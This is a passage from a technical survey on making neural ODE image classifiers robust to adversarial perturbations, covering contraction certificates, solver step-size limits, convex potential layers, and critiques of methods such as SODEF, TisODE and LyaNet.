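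Those figures call for caution because the FGSM and PGD results in the same table are inconsistent. On MNIST, Ortho-ODE kept 37.5% accuracy under FGSM with a perturbation limit of 8/255, or about 0.03, but 67.9% under PGD with a limit of 0.2. PGD is the stronger attack and its limit was about six times larger, so it should have lowered accuracy more. Either the two limits use different scales or PGD wasn't working properly.

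### Contraction without a penalty

Several papers from 2026 build contraction into the weights, so that training can't violate it. *Statistical Learning of Contractive Dynamical Representations for Composite Adaptive Control* (2026), which predicts disturbances for a controller, has the simplest construction. It writes the matrix of the dynamics as a negative definite matrix plus a skew-symmetric one. The skew-symmetric matrix doesn't affect the symmetric part of the sum, so the contraction rate is at least a constant that the designer fixes in advance. This works because the matrix acts directly on the hidden state. In σ(Az + b), the slopes of σ would let the skew-symmetric matrix affect the contraction rate, as in the two-unit example.

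Another way to deal with the slopes is to put the decay outside the activation function:

dz/dt = −z + σ(Wz + b).

The Jacobian is now −I + DW. When a unit's slope falls to zero, the unit still decays at rate 1, so ReLU is no longer a problem. *A Nonlinear Separation Principle via Contraction Theory* (2026) gives a formula that covers exactly the matrices W that satisfy its contraction certificate at rate c:

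W = 2√(1 − c) diag(eᵈ) S VᵀV − diag(e²ᵈ)(VᵀV)².

Here d is any vector, V is any invertible matrix and S is any matrix of norm at most 1. Training can adjust all three without losing contraction. With a single unit, the formula produces exactly the values W ≤ 1 − c, which is the necessary and sufficient condition for contraction at rate c. With more units, the contraction holds in a weighted norm that depends on V, so a certificate for ordinary l2 attacks must include a factor that converts between the two norms.

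*Contracting Neural Networks* (2026) explains why such formulas can be less restrictive than older ones. The older conditions often used only the fact that activation functions such as ReLU and tanh don't increase distances. These functions also never decrease, and conditions that use both facts allow strictly more weight matrices.

For l-infinity attacks, *Incremental stability in p=1 and p=∞* (2026) constructs neural ODEs that are non-expansive in the l-infinity norm, again with no penalty. It reduces the problem to building maps with a bounded Lipschitz constant, for which good architectures already exist. Requiring non-expansiveness in this norm limits rotation. In two dimensions, a linear system with eigenvalues −a ± ib qualifies only if b is no larger than a, so it can't rotate faster than it decays. The matrix A from the start of this section, with a = 0.01 and b = 1, is far outside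 this limit. The experiments so far are small ones that fit a toy flow and a four-node model of opinions.

*Tracking Finite-Time Lyapunov Exponents to Robustify Neural ODEs* (2026) addresses classification but gives no worst-case bound. A finite-time Lyapunov exponent is the average growth rate, from time 0 to T, of the small perturbation of a given input that grows the most. The method trains the network to suppress large exponents. In the two-unit example, the exponent at T = 1 is 0.42 if the slopes stay fixed, slightly below the bound of 0.44 from the logarithmic norm. The difference can be much greater in a large network, where solutions may never encounter the worst slopes for long. So the exponent measures sensitivity more accurately at the inputs where it is computed, but it covers only very small perturbations of those inputs and can't certify a radius around them.

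## Keeping the guarantee when the ODE becomes a finite network

The guarantees for contractive networks so far apply to a differential equation, but a computer runs a finite number of solver steps. Even when the flow brings every pair of states closer together, a solver step can move a pair farther apart.

Let e be the difference between two states and Δ the difference between their velocities. A forward Euler step of size h turns e into e + hΔ, and

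‖e + hΔ‖² = ‖e‖² + 2h e·Δ + h²‖Δ‖².

In a contractive system, the middle term is negative because the velocities bring the states closer together. The last term, which is never negative, arises because an Euler step keeps the initial velocity for the whole time h, even if the exact solution would have slowed down or turned.

The middle term wins if h is small enough. If the flow contracts at rate c and f has Lipschitz constant K, then e·Δ ≤ −c‖e‖² and ‖Δ‖ ≤ K‖e‖, so the step is non-expansive whenever

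h ≤ 2c/K².

This holds for any contractive ODE, but it can require very small steps. For example, with c = 0.1 and K = 10, h can be at most 0.002, so reaching T = 1 takes at least 500 layers.

### Expanding steps in the damped Hamiltonian network

Zakwan and colleagues built their MNIST networks from Euler steps of size 0.1, and the preprint used 0.5. Suppose that J preserves lengths and K, now the weight matrix, has norm 1. Their theorem then requires a damping γ of at least about 25. Where the energy has a curvature of 1 in every direction, one Euler step of size 0.1 multiplies a perturbation by

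I + h(J − γI) = −1.5 I + 0.1 J,

which stretches it by √(1.5² + 0.1²), or about 1.5. Over the same time, the exact flow would shrink it by a factor of about 12. For the step to contract in that direction, h must be below 2γ/(γ² + 1), or about 0.08. At the preprint's step size of 0.5, the perturbation would grow by a factor of 11.5 in a single layer.

The minimum γ is roughly 25‖K‖ and the steepest curvature is about ‖K‖², so at h = 0.1 a step avoids expanding perturbations in the steepest direction only if ‖K‖ is below about 0.93. If ‖K‖ is 2, the step can stretch a perturbation by a factor of about 19. These figures follow from the update rule and don't appear in the paper. Whether the trained networks expanded perturbations this way depends on their weights, which the paper doesn't report.

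Reducing h isn't always enough either. When γ is exactly at the theorem's minimum, the guaranteed contraction rate is zero, and an energy with the least favourable curvatures has a perturbation for which e·Δ = 0. Every Euler step then stretches that perturbation, however small h is.

The expansion eventually stops because tanh levels off. For a single unit without J, the layer is x − 2.5 tanh(x). Two states that start at 0.01 and −0.01 are about 0.5 apart after eight layers, 25 times their original distance. After more layers, each state alternates between about 0.89 and −0.89, and the two always have opposite signs. The exact flow would send both to zero, so the finite network can separate states that the differential equation would bring together.

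With h = 0.1 and eight layers, the network beat the ResNet by 53 points on noisy digits, about the same lead as in the preprint. If the trained layers expanded some perturbations, the contraction theorem can't explain that lead. Zakwan and colleagues describe h as small enough to treat the layers as samples of the continuous solution, but they leave solvers that preserve contraction to future work.

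### A gradient flow has a simple step limit

A larger step is safe if the dynamics follow the gradient of a convex function. Take the flow

dx/dt = −Wᵀσ(Wx + b),

where the slope of σ is always between 0 and 1, as it is for ReLU and tanh. De Marinis and colleagues used this equation for their "structured" network because the flow is non-expansive for every W. One Euler step gives the layer

x_new = x − hWᵀσ(Wx + b).

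Its Jacobian is I − hWᵀDW, where D is the diagonal matrix of slopes. The proof that the layer is non-expansive takes three steps:

1. For any vector v, vᵀWᵀDWv is a sum of squares, each multiplied by a slope between 0 and 1. It therefore lies between 0 and ‖Wv‖², so the eigenvalues of WᵀDW lie between 0 and ‖W‖².
2. The eigenvalues of the layer's Jacobian therefore lie between 1 − h‖W‖² and 1.
3. The Jacobian is symmetric, so the most it can stretch a vector is the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues. This is at most 1 if 1 − h‖W‖² ≥ −1.

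The layer is therefore non-expansive if

h ≤ 2/‖W‖².

The result still holds for ReLU, which is not differentiable at zero. Ehrhardt and colleagues prove it without a Jacobian, using the Baillon–Haddad theorem from convex analysis. For this flow, the theorem gives e·Δ ≤ −‖Δ‖²/‖W‖². Substituting this into the formula for an Euler step shows that the middle term outweighs the last one up to the same step-size limit.

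For example, with one ReLU unit, W = 2 and b = 0, the limit is h = 0.5, and the layer multiplies positive x by 1 − 4h.

| Step size h | Multiplier | Starting points | After one layer | Distance before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −0.6 | 1 and 1.1 | −0.6 and −0.66 | 0.1 → 0.06 |
| 0.5 | −1 | 1 and 1.1 | −1 and −1.1 | 0.1 → 0.1 |
| 0.6 | −1.4 | 1 and 1.1 | −1.4 and −1.54 | 0.1 → 0.14 |

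If the sign of W alternates between layers, the unit stays active, and ten layers with h = 0.6 multiply the distance by about 29. The exact flow never carries x past zero, but all three steps in the table do. A step can therefore approximate the flow poorly and still be non-expansive, which is all a certificate requires.

The layer is non-expansive but not contractive, because a unit whose slope is zero leaves perturbations unchanged in the direction it would otherwise shrink. To be contractive, the layer needs an activation function whose slope stays above zero and a W that maps no nonzero vector to zero.

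### The convex potential layer

Meunier, Delattre and colleagues (2021), in *A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks*, set the step to its limit in every layer:

x_new = x − (2/‖W‖²) Wᵀσ(Wx + b).

This is called the convex potential layer, after the function whose gradient is Wᵀσ(Wx + b). That function is Σφ(wᵢ·x + bᵢ), where φ has derivative σ and wᵢ is row i of W. It is convex because σ never decreases.

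W can take any nonzero value during training without breaking the guarantee, because a larger W gets a shorter step. With ReLU, multiplying W and b by the same positive number doesn't change the layer. If W has a single row and b = 0, the ReLU layer reflects the points on one side of a hyperplane across it and leaves the rest where they are. This folds the space without stretching it, which no flow can do because different solutions of a differential equation never meet.

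The layer needs ‖W‖, which Meunier and colleagues estimate by the power method. For a convolution, this requires only the convolution and its transpose, not the full matrix. Weights change slowly during training, so one round of multiplications per training step is enough if each round starts from the previous round's vector. Before testing, they run 100 rounds.

Brau and colleagues warn that the estimate approaches the true norm from below. Here, that makes the step too long. If the estimate is 1% too low, a layer can stretch distances by a factor of 1.04. Meunier and colleagues trained networks with 27 to 135 such layers, so the worst-case factors range from 2.9 to about 215. A real perturbation is unlikely to reach them, because it would have to follow the most expansive direction in every layer. Using 1.9/‖W‖² instead of the limit would make the layer safe even if the estimate were 2.5%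 too low.

Outside these layers, Meunier and colleagues add channels by padding with zeros, and reduce dimensions by dropping entries or by pooling with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. The whole classifier is then 1-Lipschitz, so an image with margin M has a certified radius of M/√2. The classifier's certified accuracy is close to that of other discrete networks with a known Lipschitz constant. Meunier and colleagues report training networks of up to 1,000 layers without normalisation or gradient clipping.

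They also attacked the networks with ten steps of l2 PGD. On CIFAR-10, at a perturbation size of 0.8, their smallest network was over 10 points more accurate than SOC-10, a network whose linear layers preserve lengths. They suggest that their layers often shrink perturbations, so the true Lipschitz constant is below the bound of 1 and the network is more robust than its certificates show. A ten-step attack is weak evidence for this, because a longer attack might close some of the gap.

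### Splitting the time instead of limiting the weights

*Designing Stable Neural Networks using Convex Analysis and ODEs* (Sherry, Celledoni and colleagues, 2023) uses the same gradient flow but lets large weights have a larger effect. Each block runs the flow for a fixed time h. If one Euler step would exceed the limit, the block divides h into N equal steps, where N is the smallest whole number at least h‖W‖²/2. With h = 1 and ‖W‖ = 3, for example, the block takes five steps of size 0.2, each within the limit because 0.2 × 9 = 1.8, which is less than 2.

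All the steps in a block share the same weights, so the network gets deeper during training without gaining parameters. Weight decay keeps the depth from growing without limit. The CIFAR-10 network started with 15 steps and reached 63 at most.

Sherry and colleagues compared this network with a ResNet whose blocks have the form x + Bσ(Ax + b). Setting B = −Aᵀ gives a single step of the non-expansive network, so the ResNet can represent everything the non-expansive network can before its number of steps increases. The ResNet has about twice as many parameters. They trained it once on clean images and once by adversarial training, which replaces each training image with an attacked copy. The training attack used seven steps of l2 PGD with a perturbation size of 0.5.

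At test time, they attacked all the networks with 100 steps of l2 PGD at a range of perturbation sizes. The table gives the average accuracy over that range and the time per batch of 512 images. For the non-expansive network, it gives the times at the initial and greatest depths.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Mean accuracy under attack | Training time | Classification time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
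| ResNet | 90.2% | 14.2% | 20 ms | 6 ms |
| Non-expansive network | 84.2% | 23.4% | 20 to 83 ms | 6 to 26 ms |
| ResNet, adversarial training | 90.1% | 30.4% | 163 ms | 6 ms |

The non-expansive network, trained without any attacked images, gains 9 points of accuracy under attack and loses 6 on clean images. The power method adds only 5 ms per training batch. Adversarial training does better on both measures and produces a faster classifier, but it takes about twice as long as training the deepest non-expansive network.

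Sherry and colleagues argue that, as attacks get larger, the two robust networks lose accuracy at almost the same rate, and that the difference in clean accuracy explains nearly all of the 7-point gap between them. They give that difference as 6.9 points, but their reported clean accuracies differ by only 5.9. The argument is still plausible, though it relies on the shape of the curves rather than a separate test.

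The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the step limit. Sherry and colleagues chose each network's weight decay by its validation accuracy, and the non-expansive network ended up with ten times as much as the ResNet, which might improve robustness by itself. They also don't describe any limit on the convolutions that add channels or on the final linear layer, so the guarantee covers only the blocks, and they report no certified radii. Limiting those layers as Meunier and colleagues do would extend the guarantee to the whole classifier.

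### What more accurate solvers preserve

Runge–Kutta methods evaluate f at several points, called stages, and combine the results into one step. Heun's method uses two stages, and RK4, a popular choice for general ODEs, uses four. Both follow the exact solution much more closely than Euler's method does when h is small, but that accuracy doesn't determine whether a long step preserves non-expansiveness.

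The relevant property is circle contractivity. It is defined by applying a method to the equation dx/dt = λx, with λ allowed to take a different complex value at each stage. One step of size h multiplies x by a number that depends on the values of hλ. The method is circle contractive with radius r if this number has absolute value at most 1 whenever every hλ lies in the disc of radius r centred at −r. For Euler's method, the number is 1 + hλ, so r = 1.

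Sherry and colleagues apply a 1979 theorem by Dahlquist and Jeltsch, which implies that a step along the gradient flow is non-expansive if

h ≤ 2r/‖W‖².

Heun's method and RK4 also have r = 1, so they have the same guaranteed limit as Euler's method but need two and four times the computation per step. RK4 is stable for real hλ down to about −2.79 when λ is constant, but in a neural network the slopes of σ can change between stages, so the guarantee only extends to −2. For some explicit Runge–Kutta methods the disc is a single point, so no step size is safe for gradient flows in general.

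Sherry and colleagues compared the three solvers on removing noise from photographs. They found almost no difference in quality, but at their greatest depths the networks took 236 ms per training batch with Euler's method, 466 ms with Heun's and 1,155 ms with RK4. A denoiser, like a classifier, uses only the final state, so following the path to it more accurately has little value.

Implicit Euler has no step limit. It evaluates the velocity at the end of the step instead of the beginning:

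z_new = z + h f(z_new).

Let e be the difference between two states before the step and e_new the difference after it. If the flow contracts at rate c, then

e_new·e = ‖e_new‖² − h e_new·Δ_new ≥ (1 + hc)‖e_new‖²,

where Δ_new is the difference between the velocities after the step. The left side is at most ‖e_new‖‖e‖, so the step multiplies distances by at most 1/(1 + hc). This holds for every positive h and any contractive f. In the damped Hamiltonian example, where an Euler step of 0.1 stretched the perturbation by 1.5, an implicit step of the same size would shrink it to 0.29 times its length.

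z_new appears on both sides of the implicit Euler equation, so every layer has to solve a system of nonlinear equations for every image. An inexact solution can also break the guarantee. Meunier and colleagues tried implicit Euler for their gradient flow and found that the results weren't competitive and training took too long. For a gradient flow, the implicit step is a proximal operator, a standard tool in convex optimisation. It has an explicit formula for some matrices, such as those with certain orthogonality properties, but Sherry and colleagues point out that these properties may be hard to impose on convolutions.

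Adaptive solvers have a different problem. Their steps control numerical error, not expansion, and may differ between the clean and perturbed images. Suppose that each computed final state is within η of the exact one. If the initial states are δ apart, the computed final states can be up to

exp(−cT) δ + 2η

apart. The second term doesn't vanish as the perturbation shrinks, so a certificate has to subtract it from the margin. In the earlier worked example, with a certified radius of 0.52 and an output layer that stretches distances by at most 5, an error of η = 0.01 would reduce the radius to about 0.47. A solver's tolerance usually limits only an estimate of the error in each step, so it doesn't by itself provide a value for η.

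### Solvers for rotation

Euler's method handles rotation less well than contraction. A skew-symmetric matrix moves every perturbation at right angles to itself, so e·Δ = 0 and nothing offsets the last term in the Euler formula. Ehrhardt and colleagues show this with the system dx/dt = p, dp/dt = −x, whose solutions circle the origin. Each Euler step multiplies the energy by 1 + h². With h = 0.5, eight steps multiply the energy by about 6 and the distance between two solutions by about 2.4, though the exact flow preserves both.

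The semi-implicit Euler method that Galimberti and colleagues prefer avoids this growth. In this example, it exactly conserves x² + p² + hxp, which is close to the sum of squares when h is small. At h = 0.5, the distance between two solutions therefore grows by at most 29% over any number of steps. For a nonlinear energy, the method is still symplectic, but this constant bound no longer applies.

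The midpoint rule preserves distances exactly when the rotation is linear. For dx/dt = Ax with a skew-symmetric A, a step of size 1 multiplies the state by

(I − A/2)⁻¹(I + A/2).

This is a Cayley transform, so the matrix is orthogonal. Implicit Euler shrinks distances instead, because ‖x‖² = ‖x_new‖² + ‖Ax_new‖². (Meunier and colleagues state the opposite, that it increases them.)

Meunier and colleagues show how to combine rotation with a gradient flow. If f is convex and A is skew-symmetric, the flow

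dx/dt = −∇f(x) + Ax

is non-expansive. A network can alternate an Euler step for the gradient with a midpoint step for the rotation, and it stays non-expansive as long as the gradient step is within its limit. Unlike the damped Hamiltonian network, this design needs no minimum damping, because A acts directly on the state instead of on the gradient. The cost is that the rotation has to be linear, because Meunier and colleagues prove that a function whose Jacobian is always skew-symmetric can't be anything else.

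### Letting some steps expand

A network needs only its overall map to be non-expansive, so individual steps can expand if others make up for it. Celledoni, Murari and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamical Systems' Based Neural Networks*, alternate two kinds of step:

- Contractive step: x − h₁Pᵀσ(Px + p)
- Potentially expansive step: x + h₂σ(Qx + q)

P and Q are orthogonal matrices, and σ is a leaky ReLU with slopes a and 1. The potentially expansive step can stretch distances by a factor of at most 1 + h₂. For the contractive step, the general Euler bound with c = a and K = 1 gives a factor of √(1 − 2ah₁ + h₁²). The pair is therefore non-expansive if

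(1 + h₂)√(1 − 2ah₁ + h₁²) ≤ 1.

In their experiments, a = 0.5, so the largest permitted h₂ is about 0.155, at h₁ = 0.5. Under this formula, a contractive step longer than 0.5 allows less expansion, and at h₁ = 1 it allows none.

The formula is much stricter than necessary because it doesn't account for the contractive step following a gradient. The step's Jacobian, I − h₁PᵀDP, is symmetric and all its eigenvalues lie between 1 − h₁ and 1 − ah₁. For h₁ up to 1, the step therefore multiplies distances by at most 1 − ah₁. The table compares the two bounds for a = 0.5.

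| h₁ | Contraction factor, published bound | Largest h₂, published bound | Contraction factor, eigenvalue bound | Largest h₂, eigenvalue bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.875 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.155 | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.625 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.00 |

Celledoni and colleagues enlarge their region of permitted step sizes by splitting each step in half and alternating the halves. After each training iteration, they move any step sizes outside the region back into it. At h₁ = 1, the splitting raises the largest permitted h₂ from zero to about 0.31. The eigenvalue bound would allow an h₂ of up to 0.67 for the same four half-steps, so their networks could have used considerably more expansion with the same guarantee.

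The unused room also protects the guarantee from small errors in the weights. Celledoni and colleagues use a training penalty that makes the filters only approximately orthogonal, and the contractive step contracts less in any direction that P shrinks. By the eigenvalue bound, a pair with h₁ = 0.5 and h₂ = 0.15 is still non-expansive if P shrinks no direction by more than about 28% and neither P nor Q stretches any direction. The penalty doesn't enforce limits like these, but checking that the trained filters meet them would prove that the guarantee holds.

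In a toy problem with two classes of points in the plane, Celledoni and colleagues trained 100 ten-layer networks with both expansive and contractive steps, and 100 with only contractive steps. Median accuracy was 98% for the mixed networks and 97.3% for the contractive ones. The mixed networks also had a much shorter median total integration time, 1.84 compared with 19.82. A network that can both stretch and shrink apparently needs less movement to separate the classes. They also prove approximation theorems for related networks without the Lipschitz limit.

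A CIFAR-10 experiment compared the mixed network with an unconstrained ResNet that had about twice as many parameters. Both were trained with a hinge loss at three target margins, then tested on 1,024 images attacked with ten steps of l2 PGD. The mixed network was more robust than the ResNet at every target margin, but the accuracies are reported only as curves. With cross-entropy loss and no weight constraints, the mixed network reached nearly 90% accuracy on clean images, so the architecture itself doesn't seem to prevent good accuracy.

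The layers that add channels are again unconstrained. Celledoni and colleagues still expect the whole network to be 1-Lipschitz, because the other blocks usually have small Lipschitz constants. That may be true of a particular trained network, but a certificate would have to include the measured norms of the layers that add channels.

In *Dynamical systems-based neural networks with increased robustness*, Murari and Sherry describe the mixed design as similarly robust and more expressive. The CIFAR-10 experiment doesn't test this directly, because it compares the mixed network only with the unconstrained ResNet. The non-expansive network of Sherry and colleagues isn't a suitable comparison either, because they trained it differently and attacked it with 100 steps instead of ten. A fair test would remove the expansive steps from the mixed network, retrain it and attack both versions the same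 way.

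## Neural ODEs with stable equilibria

A contractive flow that doesn't depend on time has a single equilibrium, so running it long enough pulls every class to the same state. A model can instead give each class its own equilibrium or region and let the flow carry each image to the right one. The basin of attraction of an equilibrium is the set of starting states whose solutions converge to it. If the predicted class depends on which equilibrium the state approaches, the basins are the decision regions.

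A one-dimensional example is dz/dt = z − z³, which has stable equilibria at 1 and −1 and an unstable one at 0. Positive states form the basin of 1, and negative states form the basin of −1. Over five units of time, the distance between states that start at 0.8 and 1.2 falls from 0.4 to about 0.00002, while the distance between states that start at 0.01 and −0.01 grows from 0.02 to about 1.66. The flow therefore shrinks differences within a class and enlarges differences between classes, which no contractive flow can do. But it also enlarges an attacker's perturbation that crosses the edge of a basin.

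### TisODE: penalising movement after time T

The time-invariant steady neural ODE (TisODE) of Yan and colleagues changes an ordinary neural ODE in two ways. The dynamics f no longer depend on time, and the training loss includes an extra term for each training image,

‖∫ |f(z(t))| dt‖, integrated from T to 2T,

with a weight of 0.1. The term is small if the state has almost stopped moving by time T.

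The penalty should help, for example, when a perturbed solution starts at z(s), a point the clean solution reaches at time s. Since f doesn't depend on time, the perturbed solution follows the same path, s units ahead, and is at z(T + s) when the clean one is at z(T). The distance between these final states is at most the distance the clean state travels after T, which the penalty keeps small.

The argument covers only perturbations that move the initial state along the clean solution's path. This path is a single curve in a state space with thousands of dimensions, and an attacker has no reason to restrict perturbations to it.

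Kang, Ding and colleagues (2021) raise a simpler objection in *Stable Neural ODE with Lyapunov-Stable Equilibrium Points for Defending Against Adversarial Attacks*. If f is zero everywhere, the penalty is zero, but the flow leaves every perturbation unchanged. An unstable equilibrium can also escape the penalty. Under dz/dt = 5z, a training image whose state is at 0 stays there, while nearby states move rapidly away. Other training images nearby would incur a penalty, but only for the directions in which they differ from the one at 0.

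TisODE's measured gains over an ordinary neural ODE are small. On MNIST, with noisy copies in the training set, TisODE raised accuracy under FGSM from 71.5% to 75.7% at a perturbation limit of 0.3. Under PGD, accuracy rose from 64.7% to 67.4% at a limit of 0.2 and from 13.0% to 13.2% at 0.3. Under PGD at 5/255, the gains were 1.0 points on SVHN and 2.2 points on ImgNet10.

Yan and colleagues also combined TisODE with a defence that randomly resizes and pads the image. Accuracy under PGD at 0.3 on MNIST was 66.0%, compared with 55.5% for a convolutional network with the same defence. They didn't test a neural ODE without the penalty, which might have achieved much of that gain.

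### SODEF: stable equilibria and separated classes

Kang and colleagues' design, SODEF, is explicitly trained for stability. A large pretrained network turns the image into an initial state, a small ODE processes the state, and a fixed linear layer computes the class scores.

Solutions near an equilibrium converge to it if every eigenvalue of the Jacobian there has a negative real part. Checking this directly takes a lot of computation, so Kang and colleagues use the stricter row condition for contraction in the l-infinity norm, which requires every diagonal entry to be negative and larger in absolute value than the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. They add three terms to the loss, evaluated at the initial states of the training images, that encourage f to be close to zero, the diagonal entries to be negative, and the diagonal entries to dominate their rows in this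 sense.

If the row condition held at every state, the flow would be contractive and all the classes would have to share one equilibrium. SODEF can have several equilibria only because training imposes the condition at particular states. The condition has to fail somewhere on the straight line between any two equilibria.

The loss is also weaker than the condition, because it adds up the rows before penalising them. If a Jacobian has diagonal entries of −10 and 1, and zeros elsewhere, the two sums are −9 and −11. The penalties are exponentials of these sums, so they are almost zero, yet perturbations grow in the second direction. Kang and colleagues plotted the eigenvalues of a trained SODEF network and found that all had negative real parts, whereas many eigenvalues of an ordinary neural ODE did not. The loss therefore seems to have worked at the states they examined.

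Kang and colleagues prove that the images cannot all be stable equilibria if their states fill an open region, because f would be zero throughout the region and so would its Jacobian. They then prove that, under mild conditions, some f has at least one stable equilibrium per class and satisfies the training conditions on average. Their construction pulls each class towards a chosen point at a rate β, and makes β small enough that f is close to zero at every image. This pull is weak, shrinking a perturbation by only about 5% when β = 0.01 and T = 5. For the pull to be strong while f stays small, the pretrained network must already place the states of each class close to its equilibrium.

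The resulting guarantee covers only the ODE, and only in the limit of infinite time. A sufficiently small perturbation of a stable equilibrium eventually disappears, but the theory does not specify how small it must be or bound its size at time T. Asymptotic stability allows a perturbation to be larger at that time than it was at the start. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that an exact bound is hard to derive because it depends on the data and the trained weights. They instead measured the effect of perturbations by applying FGSM directly to the initial state. At a perturbation size of 0.5, accuracy was 59.9% for SODEF, 18.5% for an ordinary neural ODE, and 0% for a network without an ODE.

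The fixed output layer assigns each class a vector of length 1 and spreads these vectors as far apart as possible. If a is the largest cosine between any two of k such vectors, the squared length of their sum is at most k + k(k − 1)a. A squared length can't be negative, so a is at least −1/(k − 1). For ten classes the lowest possible value is −1/9, which puts every pair about 96 degrees apart.

This layer matters a great deal. The table combines results from two appendices for a smaller CIFAR-10 network with linear dynamics, attacked with 20 steps of PGD.

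| ODE | Output layer | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | trainable | 93.6% | 2.6% |
| None | fixed, maximally spread | 91.5% | 20.5% |
| Stable | trainable | 91.3% | 5.6% |
| Stable | fixed, random orthogonal | 91.1% | 24.7% |
| Unconstrained | fixed, maximally spread | 91.9% | 18.8% |
| Stable | fixed, maximally spread | 91.5% | 29.2% |

The fixed layer adds 18 points without any ODE, and the stable ODE adds only 3 when the output layer is trainable. This fits the earlier argument that a trainable output layer can undo what the flow achieves. The stable ODE in these tests is dz/dt = −CCᵀz, whose solutions all converge to the origin if C is invertible. So the experiment supports combining a contractive flow with a fixed output layer, but it doesn't test separate equilibria.

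### What SODEF's attack results show

The reported gains from the full nonlinear design are very large. On MNIST under PGD at 0.3, SODEF kept 45.3% accuracy, compared with 1.6% for an ordinary neural ODE and 1.8% for TisODE. On CIFAR-10 the figures were 55.6%, 3.2% and 3.8%, with clean accuracy of about 95% for all three. However, the CIFAR-10 attack was crude because each step was as long as the whole perturbation limit, so a pixel could only be at its original value or at the edge of the permitted range.

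Kang and colleagues also used AutoAttack, a standard combination of three gradient-based attacks and a gradient-free one called Square. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, SODEF's accuracy at an l2 limit of 0.5 depended dramatically on how long the ODE ran:

| Time T | Clean | Square alone | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.0% | 84.7% | 2.0% |
| 6 | 88.0% | 87.2% | 4.3% |
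| 7 | 87.9% | 86.9% | 30.7% |
| 8 | 88.0% | 86.3% | 78.8% |
| 10 | 88.1% | 86.8% | 79.1% |

Kang and colleagues attribute this to the state needing time to converge. But strong attraction also shrinks the gradients that an attacker backpropagates through the flow, and may eventually make them useless. The Square attack can't distinguish between these explanations. At T = 1, accuracy was 84.7% under Square but 2.0% under the full set of attacks, so Square evidently misses most of this network's adversarial examples. Its failure at T = 10 is therefore weak evidence that few adversarial examples remain.

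Transfer attacks, which use adversarial examples made for another network, give conflicting evidence about whether SODEF masks gradients. SODEF's CIFAR-10 accuracy was 55.6% under direct PGD but only 34% on examples made with PGD on a plain ResNet. An attack with full access to the network shouldn't do worse than one made for a different network, and Kang and colleagues accept gradient masking as one possible reason. They reply that SODEF still beats the other neural ODEs, and in an appendix they report the opposite pattern, with 29.2% accuracy under direct PGD and 43.9% and 51.3% on transferred examples. They conclude that the ODE does not mask gradients, but that test used the small network with linear dynamics, so it can't rule out gradient masking in the nonlinear one.

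Another test added SODEF to an adversarially trained network. Its AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 53.7% to 57.8% at an l-infinity limit of 8/255. This 4-point gain is more believable than a 78-point one, but it also comes with a warning sign. The best gradient-based attack was stronger than Square without SODEF but weaker with it, leaving accuracy at 64.2% compared with 62.2% under Square. This reversal did not occur in the l2 test, where AutoAttack accuracy rose from 59.4% to 67.8%.

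### LyaNet: making the loss decay

A Lyapunov function never increases along any solution of a system, like the energy of a pendulum with friction. Engineers usually start with a system and look for such a function to prove it stable. In *LyaNet*, Jimenez Rodriguez, Ames and Yue (2022) instead start with the function, the classification loss V that the current state would give, and train the dynamics to decrease it.

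Their networks also use the image differently. Every solution starts from the same state, z(0) = 0, and the image x enters the equation itself:

dz/dt = f(z, x, t).

A perturbation therefore changes the dynamics instead of the starting point. Each image has its own flow, so no single flow has to take images of different classes to different equilibria.

The training loss at a state z is

max(0, ∇V(z) · f(z, x, t) + rV(z)),

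where r is the desired rate of decay. The first part of the sum is the rate at which V changes along the flow, so the loss is zero exactly when V falls at least as fast as rV. If this is true along the whole solution, then V(t) ≤ exp(−rt) V(0). In the version that performed best, training checks the condition at random states and times, without solving the ODE. For a 100-dimensional state, 500 samples per image were enough.

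The decay result covers the output layer as well as the ODE and holds at finite times up to T = 1. But it applies only to training images, and only if their loss is exactly zero. Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues leave generalisation to new images and approximate minimisation of the loss for future work.

They also derive a robustness condition. If the image changes by at most ε, the rate of change of V rises by at most Lε, where L is the Lipschitz constant of V with respect to the state times that of f with respect to the image. So dV/dt ≤ −rV + Lε, and solving this gives

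V(1) ≤ δ + (Lε/r)(1 − exp(−r)),

where δ = exp(−r) V(0) is the bound for the clean image. The prediction is correct if V(1) is below log 2, because the correct class then has a probability above one half.

Suppose the zero state gives ten classes equal probability, so V(0) = log 10. With r = 2, δ is about 0.31, and the network tolerates any ε below 0.88/L. If L is 100, this bound is 0.0088, or about two grey levels. Training doesn't limit L, and a higher r needs faster dynamics, which may raise L. The perturbed solution also departs from the clean one, so the decay condition has to hold at the states it visits too. Training on random samples encourages this but doesn't prove that the condition holds at all of those states.

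The table gives accuracy on clean images and under ten steps of PGD.

| Data and network | Clean | l-infinity, 8/255 | l2, 127/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, neural ODE | 91.3% | 22.1% | 70.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST, LyaNet | 92.1% | 53.7% | 74.9% |
| CIFAR-10, neural ODE | 81.5% | 24.3% | 61.1% |
| CIFAR-10, LyaNet | 82.8% | 41.0% | 61.8% |
| CIFAR-100, neural ODE | 58.4% | 7.2% | 18.3% |
| CIFAR-100, LyaNet | 58.9% | 8.9% | 18.1% |

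LyaNet loses no clean accuracy, and its l-infinity gains on the two easier datasets are large. Its l2 gain on CIFAR-10 is under a point, which is odd if the network is much more robust. The l2 test may be uninformative. Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues give a step length of 2/255, and if they also used it for l2, ten steps would cover less than a sixth of the permitted distance. The first two figures in the CIFAR-100 row exactly match those for a ResNet-18 in the same table, which suggests a copying error.

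They blame the weak CIFAR-100 result on the larger state and the high error on clean images, since their theorem requires a low loss. A second version of the method, for networks whose state is too large to sample, checks the decay only between solver steps. It slightly reduced accuracy under the l-infinity attack on all three datasets, perhaps because the steps were too coarse for the continuous-time theory to apply.

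### FI-ODE: a boundary that the state cannot cross

*FI-ODE* (Huang, Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues, 2022) turns this approach into a certificate by weakening the requirement. A state in the correct region must never leave it, a property called forward invariance, but the loss doesn't have to decay everywhere.

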